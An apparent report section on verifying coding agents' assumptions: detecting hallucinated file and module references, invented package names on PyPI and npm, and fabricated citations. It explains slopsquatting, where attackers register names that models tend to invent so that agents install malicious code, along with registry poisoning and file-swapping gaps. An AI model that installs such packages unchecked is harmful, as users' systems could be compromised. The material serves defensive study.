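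To check imports, StateMirror searches the project, Python's standard library and the installed packages, so it can report that `seriesmend` isn't installed, but not whether the package exists on a public registry.

### How often agents make such calls

Shan and colleagues measured the problem using public records of the coding agent SWE-agent fixing bugs in Python projects. They kept at most one failed and one successful run per bug, which left 4,398 runs. Software flagged suspicious calls, and people judged each one against the workspace as it was when the call was made. Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9%) were hallucinated.

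Hallucinated calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Part of that gap exists because failed runs were longer, averaging about 30 calls compared with about 16 in successful runs. Hallucinated calls were only slightly more common as a share of all calls, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

When an agent recovered, it took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to carry out the intended command correctly. In 30.3% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the command and typically continued for another 18 steps before failing the task.

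Of the hallucinated calls, 43.3% involved wrong assumptions about files and folders, and 41.9% involved wrong assumptions about Python modules and symbols. Nearly all the rest were mistakes in using the harness's own tools. For example, one agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool treated `100` as a file name.

Current models probably make fewer of these calls. These records came from two older models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, according to Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*. When Shan and colleagues later ran SWE-agent with a newer model, Qwen3.8, StateMirror found calls it could block in 79 of 475 runs (17%), compared with 44% of the older runs. The comparison is rough because StateMirror misses some hallucinated calls and the tasks were different. But missing targets are still a common reason file operations fail. They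 account for 59.5% of these failures in *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of agents on everyday computer tasks.

### How accurate the detector is

Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 suspicious calls from failed runs of four coding agents. People had judged 1,401 of these calls to be hallucinated, and StateMirror flagged 1,011 of those, for a *recall* of 0.722. It also raised 64 false alarms, so its *precision*, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 0.940. The table compares StateMirror with three language models acting as judges and with a program that extracts the assumptions and flags all of them without checking any.

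| Method | Precision | Recall | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 16.8 seconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 17.7 seconds |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 14.5 seconds |
| Flagging every assumption | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.75 milliseconds |

The judges were at a disadvantage because they saw only a summary of the project and its recent edits. A judge that could list the folders would probably do better, but it would take thousands of times longer to perform the same lookup.

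More than half of the test calls were bad, a far higher share than in ordinary work, which makes high precision easier to achieve. A trial on 385 live tasks is therefore more informative. There, StateMirror logged 50 warnings without blocking anything, and 46 of the flagged commands failed immediately.

StateMirror missed 390 hallucinated calls in the main test. In 288 of these, it failed to work out what the command assumed. StateMirror does *static analysis*, meaning it examines code without running it, but some assumptions become visible only when the code runs. Suppose the weather service's script reads a station's name from a database and opens a file with that name. The path doesn't appear in the script, so StateMirror has nothing to look up. Such cases were more common in successful runs, where recall fell to 0.532.

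Searching more deeply didn't help overall. When StateMirror also checked the imports inside the imported files, it found five more hallucinated calls but raised five more false alarms. When it went one level further, it found eight more hallucinated calls than the original version but raised eleven more false alarms. Large packages often import modules only under certain conditions or give them alternative names, which makes a static search unreliable.

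### What blocking saves

Agents usually fix the calls they are warned about. Shan and colleagues gave agents 100 hallucinated calls with StateMirror's warnings but no output from running the calls, and the agents fixed 95. In four of the other five, the agent replaced the missing symbol with a similar one that the package also lacked.

To measure the effect on whole tasks, the researchers replayed the 79 Qwen3.8 runs with calls that StateMirror could block. They replayed each run up to the bad call, blocked that call, and let the agent continue.

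| | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 739.2 seconds | 622.7 seconds |
| Average steps | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Average tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

In runs with a blocked call, about one in six, blocking saved 15.8% of the time and 11.8% of the tokens. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking. An experiment this small could have missed a small effect, but the result is plausible because a command that names a missing file produces an error anyway, and the agent usually recovers. The check reports the same problem earlier and more clearly. It doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood the bug, which would explain why so many tasks stayed unsolved.

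An early warning is more useful when a failed command can do damage. For example, if a command deletes the old temperature readings and then calls a missing script to rebuild them, the error message appears only after the readings are gone.

### When a file should be missing

The right existence check depends on the operation. To read `src/clean/gaps.py`, the agent needs that file to exist, but to create `tests/test_gaps.py`, it usually needs only the `tests` folder. A check that required every path to exist would stop the agent from ever creating a file. Anthropic's editor has a separate command for creating files, so the harness can choose the check based on the command.

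Shell commands are harder to check because one command can create a file and then use it. If the weather service's agent issues a command that runs one program to write `daily.csv` and then another to read it, the file is missing when the check runs but present when the second program needs it. Files like this were a main cause of StateMirror's false alarms. So when StateMirror can block commands, it blocks one only if something that must already exist is missing, and ignores missing files that the command is meant to create.

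Some failures are useful. An agent may run a test that it expects to fail in order to reproduce a bug, or try an import to find out whether a package is installed. StateMirror lets a test run even if an existing test file imports something that is missing, because the error can help diagnose the problem.

Interrupting an agent after every failure can make it less efficient. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a pilot study in which one agent found that the testing program pytest was missing and later installed it. When the harness added reminders to reconsider after failures, the agent tried to write alternative code and installed pytest only after several more failures.

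### When the file exists but is the wrong one

The weather service may have both `src/clean/gaps.py` and an abandoned copy, `src/legacy/gaps.py`. An existence check accepts either path. The exact-match rule for edits usually gives some protection, because the wrong file is unlikely to contain the text being replaced, but an abandoned copy may well contain it.

A misleading file path can lead a model to the wrong file. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to rank files by how likely they were to need changing. Its input for each file was the bug report, the path and up to 50 opening lines of code. The researchers took 172 cases where the model had ranked the right file first and swapped that file's path with the path of the highest-ranked wrong file, leaving the code in place. The model then ranked the wrong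 file first in 77.9% of the cases.

Training on shuffled paths reduced this to 18.6%, though on a slightly different set of cases. Agents that can open whole files vary in how much they depend on names. When Chen, Lao and colleagues replaced the paths with meaningless codes, GPT-4.1-mini did much worse, but the stronger gpt-6.1-sol was unaffected.

In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) studied the same kind of mistake in office work, such as emailing the wrong Alex. They tested five models on 60 tasks, many with an ambiguous target. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but those that didn't confirm the target before acting used the wrong target in 24–26% of runs. Agents that had to identify the target first, or ask the user, made no such mistakes but completed fewer tasks directly. The tasks were deliberately confusing, so the error rate in ordinary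 office work is probably lower.

For a coding agent, the equivalent rule would be to ask which file is meant when two fit the request equally well. This only works if the agent finds both files, so the harness could search for every file called `gaps.py` before it allows an edit.

### When the workspace changes after the check

A path can pass its check and then disappear before the agent uses it, for example because a colleague renames the folder. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Attackers can exploit the gap by swapping in a different file after a program has approved the original. Research on this problem in language-model agents is still sparse, and the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on it.

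Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025), unrelated to Song and colleagues' self-improvement paper of the same title, examined 66 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 56 of them, one step read something, such as a calendar, and a later step assumed that it had not changed. This figure counts the tasks where a change could cause a problem, not how often such changes happen in practice.

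The most effective remedy tested was to combine the check and the action in a single tool, with no model reasoning in between. In a messaging environment, this cut the average gap between the two from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Detecting the risk automatically was much harder, and the monitor caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent produced.

Exact-match editing combines the check with the action. Claude Code can edit a file that has changed since the agent last read it if the old text still appears exactly once in the current version. It also notifies the agent that the file contains other changes. In Anthropic's sample code for developers, a very short gap remains between reading the file and reopening it to write, during which another program could change it.

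If a command runs for ten minutes, a colleague can rename a file it needs after the initial check has passed. Claude Code can avoid this by working in a separate copy of the project, though the two versions may still conflict when someone merges them.

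## Checking package names against public registries

StateMirror can report that `seriesmend` isn't installed on the agent's machine, but that is true of every package before its first installation. To find out whether the package exists, the harness has to consult a *package registry*, a public catalogue from which programmers download shared code. The main registry for Python is PyPI, and the main one for JavaScript is npm. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that PyPI listed about 857,000 packages and npm about 4.2 million in July 2026. A single command, such as `pip install seriesmend`, downloads a package and makes it available to a program.

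### Why an invented name is a security risk

If nobody has registered the name, the command fails harmlessly. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) points out that installing a package can run whatever code its publisher put in it. An attacker can therefore publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, then wait for a developer or a coding agent to install it.

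This attack is called *slopsquatting*, a blend of "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspellings of popular names. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who coined it in April 2025.

Slopsquatting works only if models invent the same names repeatedly, and they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that 43% of the names came back in every run. It also describes a researcher who registered a commonly invented Python name as an empty package, which was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems account for some of any package's downloads,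 so the number of people who installed it is probably lower.

Blocking code that runs during installation isn't enough, because malicious code can also run when a program imports the package. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a campaign that published nearly 800 packages of this kind on npm within 48 hours.

### How often models invent package names

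The standard baseline comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released by mid-2024. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

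In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. The table shows two rates for each model, because a response can mention several packages or none.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Responses with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
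| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per response. It gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and an empty response can't contain an invented package. Among its responses with usable code, the per-response rate was about 3.1%.

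The large gap between commercial and open models has disappeared in this group, since the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, falls within the range of the commercial ones. But the best of the five only matches the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59% of the package names it gave.

For these figures, Churilov gave none of the models retrieval or access to a registry, mostly used default settings, and ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning level. Some of the prompts, which have been public since January 2025, may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make the rates look too low. An agent that can search the registry would probably do better, though retrieval doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that retrieval reduced the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across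 eight models.

The rate of invented packages also depends heavily on the request. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 programming tasks that mostly involved well-known Python libraries, and found no invented packages in the 1,134 resulting programs. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open-weight models to use packages that do not exist. The models wrote code for the nonexistent npm packages in 94% of cases, and the five largest models still did so in 87%. Misspelled names misled them in only 14% of cases. The weather service's agent is therefore more likely to invent a package for an unusual task than for a routine one, and is unlikely to object if a user asks for a plausible package that doesn't exist.

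### Names that every model invents

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models at once. Because different models can invent the same names, asking a second model whether a package exists is a poor substitute for checking the registry.

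Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and different developers train their models on the same tutorials. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, the web framework Ember has a module called `@ember/service`, which looks like a separate npm package but is part of Ember's main package. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character.

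Outsiders can register only some of these names. Only the organisation that owns the prefix `@ember/` can publish under it, and PyPI prohibits some names. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier, longer list, the team replied that 41 of the Python names on it could still be registered. A few names account for many of the mentions, so a registry could remove much of the risk by reserving those names.

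### How to build a reliable lookup

An existence check can go wrong in several ways even when nobody is attacking it. Churilov's procedure guards against most of them:

1. The software collects names from install commands and import statements. It discards Python's and JavaScript's built-in modules, fragments of file paths, and names that the registry's rules forbid.
2. It sets aside names that appear only in import statements and belong to a real package with a different name.
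3. It looks up each remaining name in the live registry by two methods. PyPI offers two separate lookup services. For npm, the software uses the registry itself and an outside index called deps.dev.
4. It records "exists" if the server returns the code 200 (success) and "absent" if it returns 404 (not found). Any other response, such as a server error, counts as "unknown".
5. It repeats the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name is finally absent only if both methods returned 404 in both rounds. If the methods disagree, the name is unknown.
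6. If a package exists, the software compares its creation date with the time when the model wrote the name. If the package is newer, the model invented the name and someone registered it afterwards.

Churilov looked up 2,464 names this way in November 2026. Of these, 2,257 were absent, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them, 25 belonged to packages registered since then, and 21 were unknown.

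An agent about to install a package can't wait 12 hours for the second round, and it doesn't need to, because that round is meant to keep temporary faults from distorting a published statistic. The agent should stop after a single 404, since the installation would fail anyway. It should also stop on an "unknown" until a lookup succeeds.

The second step matters because a Python package can have a different name from the module inside it. A program that contains `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, and `PIL` comes from `Pillow`. These imports are correct, so a check that searched PyPI for `cv2` and rejected the program would be wrong. But `pip install cv2` fetches whatever is registered under exactly that name, so Churilov sets a name aside only if it never appears in an install command.

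As a precaution, the software in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) translates `cv2` into `opencv-python` only after PyPI has returned a 404 for `cv2`. If it always translated first, someone could register a malicious package called `cv2`, and the check would approve `opencv-python` while the agent installed the malicious one.

Mistakes in these details can change the results considerably. The first three versions of Churilov's paper compared names with package lists saved in 2025 and counted import names as package names. The corrected rates are about a fifth lower for every model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed mentions, 189 were import names and only 51 were packages missing from the old lists. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* finds that counting Python's built-in modules as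 packages would have raised its average rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

Finding the package names in a response can be difficult. An early version of Raj and Sahu's software searched the English sentences as well as the code, and flagged words such as "github" as invented packages. It gave up on 79% of requests. After they restricted the search to code and added a table of import names, it gave up on about 30%, although the sets of prompts were not identical. Their list of invented names still includes `pkg-resources`, probably by mistake, because the common package setuptools long included a module called `pkg_resources`.

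### When someone registers the invented name

The lookup catches an invented name only while that name is unregistered. Suppose the agent writes `seriesmend` on Monday and a stranger registers it on Tuesday. The lookup rejects the name on Monday and accepts it on Wednesday, although the agent's output is the same and the agent still has no information about the package. In the notation *C*(*y*, *w*), the stranger has changed *w*. The check can then do harm, because a developer who hesitated over the unfamiliar name may be reassured by seeing that the package exists.

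This is a form of *poisoning*, in which someone corrupts the reference record that a check relies on. The agent doesn't add a package to the registry by inventing its name, but an attacker can register that name because a public registry accepts packages from anyone.

Churilov's creation dates show that people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within about six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so more of them could be malicious.

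Publishing a list of invented names might attract attackers. Churilov could test this because the list of names that all the models had invented was accidentally public from April 30, 2026. By November, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The comparison was too small to reliably detect a rise to less than about 10%, so publication may still have some effect.

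At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed. npm had replaced the malware with a harmless placeholder for 13 of these names, so a simple lookup would show that the package exists. Churilov's software therefore records placeholders separately, along with PyPI projects that contain no files.

A registered name can also be wrong without any attacker. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The PyPI package with that name formats tables as plain text and was last released in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. Dasu and colleagues report that a model recommended `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals. The real `pywfm` is an unrelated machine-learning package from 2015.

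Raj and Sahu found that such cases may be common. Their software flagged 179 package mentions as suspicious, and half of the names were already on PyPI. This probably overstates the problem in ordinary work, because about a third of their 300 prompts were meant to elicit invented package names. The count of flagged names on PyPI also depends on a classifier's judgement, and at least one flagged name, `taskgraph`, belongs to a real Mozilla project.

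Poisoning can do more lasting damage when a model is trained using checks against the registry. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) trained two models on their own answers to programming questions. Software checked every package name against a saved copy of PyPI, and training made the listed names more probable and the missing ones less probable. On reworded questions, one model's rate of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the other's from 27.8% to 6.1%. But if an attacker had registered an invented name before the researchers saved their copy, the same training would have taught the model to recommend the malicious package more often.

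### Allowing only listed names

*PackMonitor* uses constrained decoding to prevent a model from writing an unlisted package name. Its software monitors the model's output, and when it recognises the start of an install command in a code block, it restricts the model to package names on the list until the command ends.

The list held all 706,618 names on PyPI at the time. Converting it into a searchable structure takes about four seconds, so *PackMonitor* does this once and stores the result, which loads in less than a tenth of a second. Overall, responses took 7–28% longer.

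In tests on five small open models, restricting package names to a list cut the share of invented packages in install commands to zero. Without the constraint, DeepSeek-Coder's rate was 8.4%. Giving that model a selection of real package names lowered the rate to 5.8%, and asking it to review its answer lowered it to 7.6%. The constraint guarantees a rate of zero if the list is correct, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works.

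The constraint also left the models' scores on a standard programming test unchanged, whereas training can lower them. When Spracklen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on examples without invented packages, its rate of inventing packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7% on their own prompts, but its score on the programming test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

The listed name that replaces an invented one may be unsafe or unsuited to the task, and *PackMonitor* can make this harder to notice. Normally `pip install seriesmend` would fail and alert the agent to a problem, but the replacement installs without an error. The tests counted invented names and did not measure how often the replacements suited the task.

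An old list of registered packages leaves out good new ones, so the researchers recommend updating it regularly. But each update also adds any malicious packages that attackers have registered since the last one. A list saved before a model began to invent `seriesmend` would still block the name after someone registered it. An out-of-date list can therefore offer some protection against slopsquatting, though it is a defect when measuring how often models invent packages.

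The researchers tested only `pip install` commands in chat responses. An agent can also add a package by editing a list of requirements, as the weather service's agent did, and the tested version doesn't monitor such files. The method also requires control over the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial models usually don't have. Those users can instead look up each name after the model writes it, which would catch the same unregistered names.

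### Age, approved lists and lockfiles

Once a name is on the registry, a check has to use other evidence to decide whether to trust it.

| Check | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Names that nobody has registered | Any registered package, whether unsuitable or malicious |
| Malware database | Packages that someone has reported | Malware that nobody has reported yet |
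| Age and other metadata | New packages with little history | Old packages that do something else, such as `tabula` |
| Approved list | Everything that the organisation hasn't accepted | Mistakes by the people who approve packages |
| Lockfile | Packages and versions that the project hasn't recorded | A bad package that is already in the record |

Malware databases are useful but incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that eight malicious packages together reached 40,000 downloads and that published warnings did not cover some of the threats.

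Hillah and colleagues check a package's *metadata*, the information that the registry displays about it. Their software looks for packages that are less than 180 days old and have only one release, no named author or almost no description. Many legitimate new projects fit this profile, so the software gives each warning a probability that the package is bad. For a new package with no author, the probability starts at 30%, as if reviewers had already found 3 bad packages and 7 good ones. If a reviewer clears one package, the estimate falls to 3/11, or 27%. If reviewers clear 20 and find no bad ones, it falls to 3/30, or 10% (the paper prints 13%). The researchers chose the starting values by judgement rather than measuring them.

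In a test with 600 programs, this check produced ten warnings that a registry lookup would not have. All ten concerned two young packages, both named in the prompts, and the researchers did not determine whether either was harmful. The result shows that the software can flag a young package, but not how often it would catch a real attack. Attackers can also imitate a respectable record. Raj and Sahu's classifier relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to the code-hosting site GitHub, and an attacker can easily add such a link.

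An *approved list* contains only packages that someone in the organisation has accepted. An attacker can't get a package onto it just by registering a name, so it protects against slopsquatting much better than the registry does. However, someone has to review each new package, and developers may have to wait. *PackMonitor* can use such a list in place of the full registry, which would limit a model to recommending approved packages.

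A *lockfile* records the exact version of each package a project uses, usually with a checksum, a short code that changes if the package's contents change. Installers can be set to refuse anything that doesn't match the lockfile. If the weather service used this setting, `seriesmend` would fail to install even after someone had registered it, because the project had never used it and so it wouldn't be in the lockfile. But an agent that can edit the lockfile can add `seriesmend` itself, and later installations would accept it. The service could let the agent install anything already in the lockfile and require a person to approve every addition. That person would need to check what the package does, since neither its presence on PyPI nor its age shows that it fills gaps in temperature readings.

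## Checking that cited works exist

The weather service's agent also cited a journal paper to support its six-hour rule. Looking up a paper is harder than looking up a package, which has one exact name in one official registry. No catalogue lists every scholarly work, and authors cite the same work in different ways, for example by dropping a subtitle. A reference check therefore has to search several indexes and decide how close a match must be.

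### How a reference check works

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references with this procedure:

1. Software extracts the reference list from each manuscript.
2. It splits each reference into fields, such as authors, title and year.
3. It searches for the title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and compares the results with the cited title. This search matched 95.1% of the references.
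4. A language model removes unmatched references to things other than academic works, such as news articles. This left 2.33% unmatched.
5. The software extracts the remaining titles more carefully and searches again, which left 1.54%.
6. It searches Google Scholar, which covers more works. Only references that also fail this search count as unmatched.

If the procedure had stopped after step 3, it would have flagged two or three references in a typical list of 50, and most of the flagged references would have been genuine.

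The result also depends on how the software scores a match. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gives each candidate up to 100 points:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. A score of 80 or more counts as a confirmed match. If the agent cites a real paper correctly but leaves out the last four words of a ten-word title, the similarity is 0.6. The reference then gets 36 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and fails with a score of 76. If the agent instead gives the right title and year but invents the authors, the score is 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, and the reference passes.

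A DOI simplifies the lookup because it leads to a single record. The software still has to compare the title in that record with the cited title, since a model can attach a real DOI to an invented paper.

### Why an unmatched reference may be real

In January 2026, a researcher reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to an existing work. Ten months later, the same researcher withdrew that figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026). A new audit of the same papers found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged.

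The first audit read the references from PDF files. Where the conversion to text lost a space, the software joined a DOI to the web address after it, looked up the combined string and found nothing. It also treated pieces of tables as references. It found no references in 16 of the papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files. The automatic search still left 326 that needed a person's judgement.

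| Verdict | References |
|---|---|
| Real work, found as cited or under another title | 189 |
| Web page, report, thesis or similar | 79 |
| Real work missing from the indexes searched | 19 |
| Real work with a damaged entry | 18 |
| Fabricated | 13 |
| Real work with an altered title or author | 4 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

A lookup can fail even when the cited work exists. Indexes often lack older books and works in languages other than English. Citations in some academic fields omit titles, so they can't be searched by title. The digital library of the ACM, a computing society, shows some DOI-like identifiers that were never registered, so looking them up fails.

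A wrong author in a citation isn't always a model's invention. One survey wrongly credited a *Nature* article to "Jo, A." İlter noticed that the name resembles the article's illustrator's, Pawel Jońca, and suspects that software copied the wrong credit.

Web addresses are also hard to check because pages disappear. A dead link may be invented, or it may point to a page that existed when the author cited it. A copy in a web archive can show that the page existed, but many genuine pages were never archived.

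Current tools wrongly flag many correct references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, of which 71 were correct and 33 were invented or had serious errors. The tools flagged between 20 and 53 of the correct references. RefChecker detected 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 correct ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest correct references, 20, but missed 15 bad ones.

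Letting a language model do the searching can cause it to wrongly flag more genuine references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested models on 1,119 references, some genuine and some faulty. With a lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 99.0% of the faulty references but also flagged 43.1% of the genuine ones, about 3.4 times its rate without the tool. Agents tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or if its details contradict a record, and sending the remaining doubtful cases to a person.

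When few references are invented, even a checker with a low false-alarm rate can flag more real references than invented ones. Working from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 47.6% of invented references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of real ones. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 references are invented, it will flag about 10 invented references and 49 real ones. If only 4 in 1,000 are invented, it will flag about 2 invented references and 50 real ones.

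An invented reference can also pass a check. Nine of İlter's 13 were *chimeric*, meaning they combined parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cited the well-known paper "Self-Refine" with its correct identifier but gave it invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the identifier would seem to confirm it. Automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, partly because the altered titles often no longer led to the real paper.

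### How many invented references reach the literature

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of unmatched references over time in 2.5 million papers, without trying to decide which individual references were invented. The share was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they treated that earlier level as the normal rate of indexing gaps and parsing errors. They attribute the rise since then to language models. If 1.0% of references were unmatched before and 1.4% are now, the estimated share of invented references is 0.4%.

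The table gives the estimates for August 2025. The first three collections hold preprints, which are papers that authors share before peer review, and the fourth holds published articles.

| Collection | Estimated invented share | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
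| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers worked from a 10% sample.

The estimate assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed at their old level. They could have risen if, for example, authors began to cite more very recent papers that indexes had not yet listed. Manuscripts and fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' explanation. Language models therefore probably caused much of the rise, but this evidence doesn't establish how much.

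Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues found a far lower figure in a different audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet* and summarised by Badalova and Mayr. Topaz's team checked about 97 million references that carried a DOI or a PubMed number. They counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier didn't match the cited work and its title appeared in none of the major databases, and they found 4,046 such references. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

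Topaz told the reporter 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*) that false alarms were the hardest technical problem and that early 2026 had 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.27% of references is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, since articles in their sample averaged 51 references. The *Lancet* audit may have missed many invented references because it skipped those without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues' figure may be too high because it includes any increase in ordinary errors. The true number probably lies between the two.

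İlter's 0.14% is also lower than the 0.39% for arXiv. But 11 of those 13 fabricated references came from two papers, so a different sample of 50 papers could easily have given a different rate.

Existing safeguards stop only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that 2.2% of their references were invented by August 2025, about 4.5 times the share in accepted manuscripts. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and because arXiv accepts many more papers than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of invented citations still got through. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

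Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. An editor who looks only for obviously bad reference lists will miss most of the affected papers.

### How often models invent references

Naser asked ten models for papers on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no search tools. Software then searched three indexes for the 69,557 citations the models produced. The table shows the share of citations that failed at two thresholds of the scoring formula.

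| Model | Score below 80 | Score below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Naser treats the first column as the models' fabrication rates, but most of those failures were probably citations of real papers with imperfect details. In a sample of 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, a model with web search found 71 to be real. Using the lower threshold cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4% and moves Llama 4 Maverick from fourth place to second.

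The totals also include prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from, which probably lowered the rates. When models had to recall papers themselves, 55.0% of citations scored below 80 if the prompt asked for foundational work, and 74.1% if it asked for recent work. Recent papers have had less time to appear in training data.

Naser also concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for references, because 3,030 responses to a control prompt contained none. But the control prompt told the models not to cite any papers, so this result is weak evidence of what they would do without that instruction.

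The ten models are mostly small or mid-sized, and results differ for tools that can search. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and reports that such tools almost never invent references. They retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation.

### Filters that use no index

Naser suggests keeping only the references that several models give independently. Titles from a single model had a confirmed match in an index 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more. Asking one model the same question three times had a similar effect, with matches for 28.6% of titles that appeared once and 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Invented titles tend to vary between attempts, while well-known real titles recur.

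These figures may be too favourable. If the analysis included the prompts that supplied a list of real papers, several models would have picked the same papers from the list, which would raise the match rate regardless of what the models remembered. The filter also discards real work that is not famous. For each model, half of the verified papers had at least 359 citations, whereas a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. A specialised study of gaps in temperature records might therefore fail the filter even if it existed. Models also sometimes invent the same thing, as they did with 104 package names.

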